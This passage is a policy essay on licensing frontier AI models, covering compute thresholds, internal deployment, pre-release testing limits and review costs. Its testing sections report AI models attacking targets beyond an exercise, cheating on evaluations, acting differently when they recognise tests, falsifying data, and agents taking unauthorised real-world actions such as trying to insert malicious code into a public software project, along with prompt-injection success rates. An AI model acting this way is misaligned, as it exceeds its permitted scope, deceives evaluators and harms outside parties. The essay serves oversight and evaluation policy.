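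Other governments could also copy the numerical tests. A company that knows it needs 90 per cent acceptable answers has a definite target to prepare for, even if it dislikes the questions. TC260 published these thresholds six months after the Measures took effect, so they can't explain how the system lasted through its first months. A democracy would want different questions, preferably about dangerous capabilities, and the science of testing for those is less settled.

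The CAC's order of events is perhaps the most useful thing to imitate. It published a draft and made its largest concession before the rule took effect. India also softened its original plan, but it issued its rule before learning of the objections and, unlike the CAC, had to withdraw it publicly.

Chinese cities pay rewards for filings, so developers may gain money by filing instead of losing it, and they have less reason to lobby against the requirement. Other countries could do the same, but their reviews might become less strict.

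The remaining reasons come from China's political system. No Chinese opposition party can promise to repeal the Measures on its first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order. A Chinese founder who publicly attacked the filing rules would take a much greater risk than the Indian founders who attacked MeitY's. The government also wants to control what chatbots tell people about politics, so it does not need public support for AI safety to keep the system going. It has done so despite its AI race with the United States.

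Because China's filing system faces no open opposition, its survival is also poor evidence that it works well. American and Indian companies exposed the faults in their governments' rules within days, partly because they could complain freely. If China's system is delaying useful models or turning away good companies, the people who know have little reason to say so.

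## Which models a rule should cover

Laws on frontier models increasingly require similar things of developers, such as assessing risks and publishing a safety framework, but CSIS finds that they differ in which developers and models they cover. A permission rule can define which models it covers by a descriptive term such as "under-tested", training compute, measured capability, or the model's use or audience.

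| Trigger | Who can apply it | When the answer is known | How to avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality word | Only the official who interprets it | When the official decides | Declare the testing finished | Shifts with officials' views |
| Training compute | The developer, from its own plans and records | Roughly, before training starts | Stay just under the number, copy a stronger model, or add computation at the time of use | Covers more and more ordinary models and misses efficient ones |
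| Measured capability | Whoever holds the test | During or after training | Don't test, or add tools after the test | The tests go out of date |
| Use or audience | The developer or its customer | When someone chooses the use, often near launch | Describe the product differently, or keep it in-house | New uses fall outside the list |

India's advisory showed the problem with using words about quality to define which models a rule covers, but such words are still in use. According to Axios, the unpublished White House framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and neither term has a clear definition. Officials may be able to use the classified test to decide which models are covered, but a start-up that can't see the test can't use it to check its own model.

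Basing a rule on how software is used is reasonable for software with one job, such as ranking job applicants, but it works badly for general-purpose models because nobody can list their uses in advance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on access to jobs or services. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. If the danger is that a model deceives its users, a rule based on use also puts duties on the wrong people, because users can hardly be expected to detect the deception.

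### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance from two numbers. Parameters are the model's adjustable values, mostly its weights, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust it. So:

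training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Heron, the model from the imaginary company Larkfield, has 400 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is under a threshold of 10^26. Larkfield would need to train Heron on about 42 trillion tokens to cross it.

Other thresholds would lead to very different results for Heron. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include compute thresholds. Two of those four would prohibit Heron, and the other two would require licensing or monitoring. The American bills that set the threshold at 10^26 would not cover it.

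### What the number misses

The calculation above leaves out post-training. Lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds when pre-training used roughly 99 per cent of training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. If post-training made up 20 per cent of Heron's total, that total would be 9 × 10^25, still under the threshold, but at 28 per cent Heron would reach it.

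California's S.B. 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, but a drafter must still decide what else to count. Larkfield may have used another model to write some of Heron's training data, or restarted a failed run from a saved copy and repeated some of the work. Counting the computing power used for either could bring Heron under the rule, so Larkfield would have a strong interest in excluding it. Officials would also have to trust Larkfield's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing thresholds rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them.

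Training on a stronger model's output creates a bigger gap in the rule. If Larkfield trains a 30-billion-parameter Heron Mini on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by Heron, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^24, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. Heron Mini may still gain a good part of Heron's ability.

The formula also leaves out the computation used when a model runs. Heron needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and 100 times as many if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. Models built to reason this way do better on many tasks when they reason for longer, but their training figure stays the same. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

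*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. This score would track capability better, but it would be hard to write into a release rule because Larkfield doesn't know before launch how much compute its customers will pay for.

### How far compute still tracks capability

Training compute is still a fairly good guide to who could build a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the 10^26 threshold, arguing that only a few companies can manage training runs that large, once or twice a year, and that officials can ask for a risk assessment before a run starts.

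Training compute is an imperfect guide to which models deserve a review. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the small models crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, though OpenAI has not published the figures. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. That finding is evidence of weak safeguards rather than high capability, but a reviewer would want to know about it. Ferren and Nguyen write in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that by June 2026 researchers had used open-weight systems to reproduce the kind of reasoning about software flaws that made Mythos famous.

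Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." Ansari is right if "determines" means that nothing else affects capability. But the paper classifies governance methods and doesn't measure how capability varies with compute, so it can't show that compute has become useless as an indicator of capability.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, covering more ordinary models and missing more capable ones. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase every two years. Only a few models exceeded 10^26 in late 2025, but extrapolating earlier trends gives about 81 by the end of 2028, with a plausible range of 45 to 148. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A regulator can raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models, but then more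 of the efficient, capable ones will fall below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by covering companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. This is a good way to decide which companies to supervise, but it doesn't settle which of their releases must wait for permission. A small firm that cheaply copied a strong model would also not be covered.

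### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

A rule based on measured capability would directly target what officials care about, but a model would have to be tested to find out whether the rule requires testing. Executive Order 14409 addresses this problem by letting developers ask officials about a model that is still under development. This helps only if the developer suspects its model is covered and wants to find out.

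Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a rule applies to models because they have dangerous properties, developers have a reason to avoid looking for those properties. This would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

A two-step rule would remove most of that incentive:

1. Every model above a modest compute threshold takes a short, standard set of tests. So does any model adapted or copied from one that needed a full review.
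2. Only models that score above a set line go to full review.

The developer can't avoid the first step by staying ignorant, because it knows how much compute it used and where its training data came from. Ansari likewise supports using compute only as a pre-screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that regulators can use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. For example, if models just above the threshold begin to do well on dangerous tasks, the regulator should lower it.

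Screening models before full review could save a lot of testing time. If 40 models a year cross the compute threshold, and a testing team needs two days to screen each one and 30 to review it fully, reviewing them all would take 1,200 team-days. Screening all 40 and fully reviewing the eight with the highest scores would take 320 (80 for screening and 240 for review). This matters because, as Ferren and Nguyen point out, too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do the work, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous models through untested. The regulator should set a low cutoff score for full review, since missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than spending 30 team-days on an unnecessary review. Even then, the scheme would miss any dangerous model that the short test scored below the cutoff.

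### Updates and fine-tuned versions

Developers change their models constantly, and a regulator can't review every change, so rules usually require a new assessment only after a "material" change. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that under the European and American rules they studied, the company largely decides what is material. They describe a model that is assessed in January and then adjusted daily by its developer through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important.

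A regulator could fix part of this by comparing each version with the last one it reviewed, not with the last one released. Suppose that a gain of 10 points on a test of hacking ability requires a new review, and that Larkfield's monthly updates to Heron add three points each. No single update would require a review, but the fourth would bring Heron's total gain since its last review to 12 points, so the regulator would review it again.

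The same problem arises before launch, because an early version may differ from the one the public gets. Axios reported that in August 2026 American officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Fine-tuning by other people is harder to handle. If a hospital trains Heron on another 100 million tokens of medical text, the training takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a few millionths of the original compute. A rule that counts only the new training will miss every such version, including one whose maker has removed the safeguards. If the rule also counts the original training, it could require permission for thousands of harmless adaptations of any model over the threshold. It seems better to make the original developer test before release what a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out, and to require a new review only from someone who removes safeguards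 or deliberately adds a dangerous ability.

### Open weights and foreign models

The White House framework's exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds because nobody can recall published weights. Its statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release is more sensible. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, the Daily Signal reported.

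There is still a serious argument for the exemption, because many open developers are small and a long review could end their projects. The two-step rule would address much of this concern, since most small models would go through only the screen and not the long review.

Foreign competition is the harder objection. If American developers must wait for permission while anyone can download a Chinese model of similar ability, the rule delays American models without keeping the capability from attackers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading families of Chinese open models.

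A government can instead regulate access within its own borders. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Either step could keep a foreign model out of many American products, but neither would stop a criminal from downloading the weights. The same hosting rule could also apply to domestic models.

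### Models used only inside the developer

A rule that begins at public release doesn't cover internal use, and companies have good reason to use their best models internally, especially to speed up AI research. Kwon and Casper explain that internal use can be riskier than public use because internal versions may comply with any request and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. There are also no customers or outside researchers to notice when something goes wrong.

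Events in the summer of 2026 made the argument for covering unreleased models much stronger. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so a rule covering only public release would not have applied to them. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) also wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

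California and New York already require large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines that word. Regulators receive summaries but not the underlying test results, so Kwon and Casper see no way for them to verify what developers report.

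The main objection to covering internal use is that the rule would also cover research. A laboratory may try dozens of versions of a model in a week, most of which it will never release, and internal use has no launch day on which to require permission. Safety researchers also need to run dangerous models to study them. Waiting for official permission each time would slow the safety research that a permission rule depends on.

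Kwon and Casper suggest looking at how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. Under this approach, Larkfield could study Heron freely on an isolated computer, but would have new duties once Heron began writing code for the company's products.

However, the summer's attacks came out of research and testing, so a broad exemption for research would leave out the cases that prompted the debate. It would therefore be better to base the rule on what a model can reach than on why the company is running it. An experiment on a sealed-off machine could go ahead without approval, while one that might reach the internet would have to meet containment rules, even if Larkfield called it a test. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of research protocols, which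 could set such rules without requiring separate permission for each experiment.

Officials would still need to know that a model exists. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an otherwise enthusiastic review of S. 2938, criticises the bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill lets officials request code and weights, but they can't use that power on a company they don't know is covered. A compute threshold would help with this, despite its faults. Larkfield knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so it could notify the regulator then, long before anyone has to decide whether Heron is dangerous.

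## What testing before release can show

Once a rule covers a model, reviewers have to test it. They can test what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it tends to behave when acting on its own. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that it "passed its safety tests" means little unless we know which tests.

### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

To test ability, reviewers usually switch off the filters and try as hard as they can to get the model to succeed. A low score is the most reassuring result, because a model that really can't break into a company's network stays harmless in that respect even if a thief steals its weights or a user gets past its filters. But a low score shows only that the testers didn't get the model to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model on 3 September, calls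 such results "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

Reviewers test safeguards by leaving the filters on and trying to get harmful help. A pass applies only to the version tested and to attackers no more skilled or patient than the testers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks that hid hostile instructions in material the model would read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5 per cent succeeded against Astra, compared with 27 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but still a poor defence against someone who can keep trying. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still got past some of the safeguards within days of the launch.

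Reviewers test behaviour by giving the model a task that it could finish by doing something it shouldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). After AISI made a small change to the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). The rate therefore depended on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

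A perfect score on behaviour tests doesn't rule out many failures after release. Suppose Larkfield's model Heron behaves well in all of 500 independent runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour were *p*, the chance of 500 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^500, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 0.6 per cent. The testers therefore can't rule out rates up to about 0.6 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. If customers gave Heron a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 6,000 of them at that rate.

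| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model couldn't do the task with the testers' tools, time and budget | Whether someone with more of these could make it succeed |
| Safeguards | These attackers didn't get harmful help from this version | Better attackers, and copies without the filters |
| Behaviour | The model behaved acceptably in these scenarios | Other situations, and whether it behaved well because it recognised a test |

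Of these tests, the strongest evidence for releasing a model comes from those showing that it lacks dangerous abilities, but frontier models are becoming too capable to pass them. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The case for releasing a model this capable depends on tests of its safeguards and behaviour, and passing those is weaker evidence that it is safe.

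### Seven days with Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, so they had at most seven days if they started at launch. They finished before the planned release of the weights, a step nobody could reverse. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

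ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it six and seven times.

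The institutes judged Kimi K3 to be significantly behind the most advanced models. They also found that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way into the network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

The institutes had no power to delay the release of a Chinese company's model weights, but the assessment could give defenders a few days' warning.

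The one completed attack seems more important than the gap between Kimi K3 and the frontier. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. Three months later, Kimi K3, which performed between those two models, was about to be available for anyone to download, with safeguards that hadn't stopped the testers.

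Still, this evidence is limited. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in ten from three in ten. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

### Why test results mislead

Bengio and colleagues' general warning, that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use, has several separate causes.

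Testers may not draw out everything a model can do. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts gave it web access, which Irregular had not, and up to 64 helper agents. Astra then broke into the official version of a widely used browser after 41 hours in total, and into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different. But a reviewer who had seen only Irregular's results would have badly underestimated the model.

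AISI has found that raising a test's token limit also changes both the measured ability of models and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

Refusals can also hide ability. Astra scored 63 per cent on a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, well below the experts' mark of 80 per cent. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, its score rose to 90 per cent, above the experts' mark.

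Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task's scope or rules don't allow, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If testers miss the cheating, they may credit a model with a dangerous ability it doesn't have. AISI reads transcripts by hand to avoid this mistake, which slows the work.

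A model may also recognise a test and act differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short.

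A model that recognizes it is being tested could behave worse than it otherwise would, not just better. It might attack a simulated company because it has worked out that the company isn't real. AISI raises this possibility about Astra's 60 bad runs. It also warns that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model's belief that it is only in a test offers little reassurance.

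Testing a model can itself put outsiders at risk, as AISI learned from its own work. In July it ran a cyber exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, and can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI is now restricting internet access and building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. A government that makes testing compulsory will have to take this risk with every powerful model it reviews.

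Test results also go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial system. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished it in three of ten attempts and had doubled its successes on "The Last Ones" to six. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the slower one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

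A review can become incomplete even if the model doesn't change. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the system card to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Officials would have learned little about dots from a review that covered Astra only as a chatbot or programming assistant.

Finally, people write tests for dangers they already know about. AISI based its test for attacks on outside software projects on real cases of models attacking them. OpenAI built one of its main behaviour tests after the Hugging Face incident. Coverage of other dangers is growing slowly. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks and the first product of its partnership with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

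### Asking what a model adds

For these reasons, a pass should not be treated as proof of safety. They are a weak argument against testing, though, because even an imperfect test can find something worth fixing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, uncovered two unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. The company's engineers had thought them useless to an attacker until researchers showed otherwise.

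Reviewers can also learn more from tests by asking whether a model adds to the risk posed by what is already available, which is easier to answer than whether the model is safe. Many testing errors cancel out in this comparison. For example, a test that misses a third of every model's ability understates each one but can still rank them correctly.

This works only if the error is about the same for each model. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent, so Astra might have behaved better because it noticed the test more often. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. That is a sensible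 check, but it can exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote down that awareness.

Anthropic relied on the comparative standard in the Fable 5 dispute when it argued that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. This is a strong argument about a single finding on a single model, but the standard has a serious flaw as a rule for approving one model after another, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If a regulator approves any model that raises the risk by no more than 10 per cent over the most dangerous one available, then after ten approvals that each follow the rule, the risk could be 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10).

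In April 2026, only Mythos Preview could finish the test "The Last Ones". By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it. A regulator applying the comparative standard to this test might have refused a model in April and approved an equally capable one in July, even though the second could do just as much damage to a poorly defended company.

The standard lets the least careful developer decide how much danger is acceptable for everyone, because a dangerous model becomes acceptable as soon as one company has released something similar. Defenders of the standard can reply that refusing the July model would protect nobody, since attackers could use one of the others. That may well be true of any one release.

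If Larkfield wants to publish Heron's weights, the regulator should compare Heron with the best model that people can already download, not the best one available through a company's website. A hosted model whose filters usually work gives attackers less help than one they can download and alter. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

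The standard is least useful for judging behaviour. A new model that falsified data in 30 of 100 runs would do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36, but it would still be too unreliable to trust with data.

A regulator could limit the drift by fixing the baseline at a date, for example the models available on 1 January 2027, and moving it only after a public decision. It could also set a few absolute limits that apply whatever the comparison shows. It would then sometimes refuse a domestic model even though a foreign one of equal ability can be downloaded for free. That drawback seems worth accepting for the most severe dangers, but probably not for the rest.

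### Who can do the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test models before release. The count may include work from before June 2025, when the Commerce Department re-established an older institute as CAISI. If it doesn't, CAISI averaged between three and four assessments a month.

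ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) called the organisation that does this testing "tiny" in November and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The claim about publishing is partly right but too strong. The centre has published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the 2026 models that NIST names in its list of the centre's work are all Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Without similar reports on American models, outsiders can't judge how good the centre's tests before release are.

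AISI publishes much more. It had over 30 researchers by May 2024, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million from several partners, though this money pays for outside research, not model testing. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind. Even so, it did not have enough time to complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when the model works as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

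Governments that lack testers could borrow them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have technical staff and secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. States are short of testers too, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators to make S.B. 53 work.

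In the autumn of 2026 the two leading American developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

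OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if it lasted past a launch.

Embedding evaluators should help most with the shortage of time, because they can start before the model is finished. Apollo's three days with Astra were too few for firm conclusions. Embedding does less to relieve the shortage of evaluators. METR now has staff or an agreement at both companies, and AISI also wants it to review the July incident, so three of the most important checks on frontier models depend partly on one non-profit.

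## How long a review should take and what mistakes cost

The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra ran short of time. Longer reviews would let testers learn more but would also delay the release of useful models. How long a review should take depends on how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model and how much from delaying a safe one.

### False approvals and false holds

A false approval lets a dangerous model through review, and a false hold delays or blocks a safe one. The political scientists Carpenter and Ting call these Type I and Type II errors in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* and give a medical example of each.

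Carpenter and Ting's example of a false approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. A scientist at the FDA suggested that 27,000 to 55,000 people had died because they took Vioxx instead of a similar drug. Their example of a false hold is the late arrival in America of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay of one of them caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting know of no study confirming this.

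Evidence about false holds is usually weaker because it is hard to identify the people a missing drug would have saved. For the same reason, the public is less likely to blame officials for these mistakes. Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, whose argument appears in NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, observes that a harmful approval brings press attacks and congressional investigations, while a false hold is usually a "nonevent". An official who wants a quiet career will therefore hold too many drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* names AIDS patients as a rare exception, because they were organised and vocal enough to make officials answer for withholding drugs. Both sources are critical of the FDA, but their account of the incentives is convincing.

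So far, AI officials have faced pressure to approve models quickly, because developers and customers complain about delays immediately and no approved model has yet caused a disaster like the 1937 drug poisoning. If one did, officials would probably become as cautious as drug reviewers.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay plus the cost of wrongly blocking safe models:

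p·s·L > d·t + (1 − p)·f·W

On the left, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the chance that review catches a dangerous model, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. On the right, d is the loss from each day of delay, t is the number of days, f is the chance that review blocks a safe model, and W is the loss from blocking one. d should include losses to users as well as to the developer, but should count only the new model's advantage over what they already have.

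These numbers are all invented. Suppose that review catches half of dangerous models, and that catching one avoids a loss of $10 billion. Each day of delay costs $2 million, and review wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe models, at a cost of $500 million each. A 30-day review then costs $60 million in delay, plus an average of up to $25 million from blocking safe models. It breaks even if about 1.7 per cent of models, or one in 59, are dangerous. A 90-day review raises the cost of delay to $180 million and the break-even share to about 4.1 per cent, or roughly one in 25.

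| Change to the invented example | Break-even p, 30 days | Break-even p, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Review catches 10% of dangerous models, not 50% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Loss is $100 billion, not $10 billion | 0.17% | 0.41% |
| Delay costs $1 million a day, not $2 million | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Rivals would cause half the loss anyway | 3.4% | 8.1% |

The accuracy of the tests matters more than the length of the review. If testers catch only a tenth of dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous (p) must be higher to justify their 30-day review than to justify a 90-day review by better testers.

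A short screening test before full review also helps, because it raises p, the chance that a model is dangerous, among the models that remain. If one model in 40 is dangerous, a 30-day review of all 40 is worthwhile but a 90-day review isn't. If the screen cuts the 40 to eight and keeps the dangerous one, p rises to 12.5 per cent, and even the 90-day review is worthwhile by a wide margin.

The example understates the value of long reviews because it assumes that the extra 60 days, which cost $120 million, catch no more dangerous models. If p is 5 per cent, the longer review recovers that cost if it raises the share of dangerous models caught from 50 to 74 per cent. If p is 2 per cent, it can't recover the cost even by catching every dangerous model.

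Extra review time also brings diminishing returns. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models a regulator that learns about a product's quality from a steady stream of noisy evidence. The regulator's uncertainty, measured as a variance, starts at v and falls to 1/(1/v + t/σ²) after t days, where σ² measures the noise. If the first 30 days halve the uncertainty, halving it again takes another 60. For AI the gains may stop sooner, because repeating a test that the model recognises adds little evidence.

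### What the formula leaves out

The formula works badly for catastrophes. If the loss is $1 trillion, a 30-day review breaks even when p is about 0.02 per cent, so almost every frontier model would need one. But no test can distinguish a risk of 0.02 per cent from one of 0.002 per cent, so the result would depend on a guess. An absolute limit is easier to defend than this formula for the worst dangers.

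It also leaves out whether officials can undo a mistake. They can later approve a model they wrongly held back, but they can't recall weights once they are published. Carpenter and Grimmer's model assumes that approval is irreversible or hard to reverse, which fits open-weight models better than chatbots and is a reason to review open-weight models for longer.

Review has less benefit when rivals don't wait, as the last row of the table illustrates. Anthropic has conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This is a strong argument against relying on one careful company. It is a weaker argument against a rule that makes all the leading domestic developers wait, although foreign developers could still release their models.

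The invented example also leaves out two benefits of review. First, testers can use what they learn from one model on the next. If those lessons were worth $20 million in the example, the 30-day break-even would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent. Second, review changes what developers submit, so p isn't fixed. If a veto makes firms test more, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, some of the benefit would come from models that developers fixed or abandoned before any official saw them.

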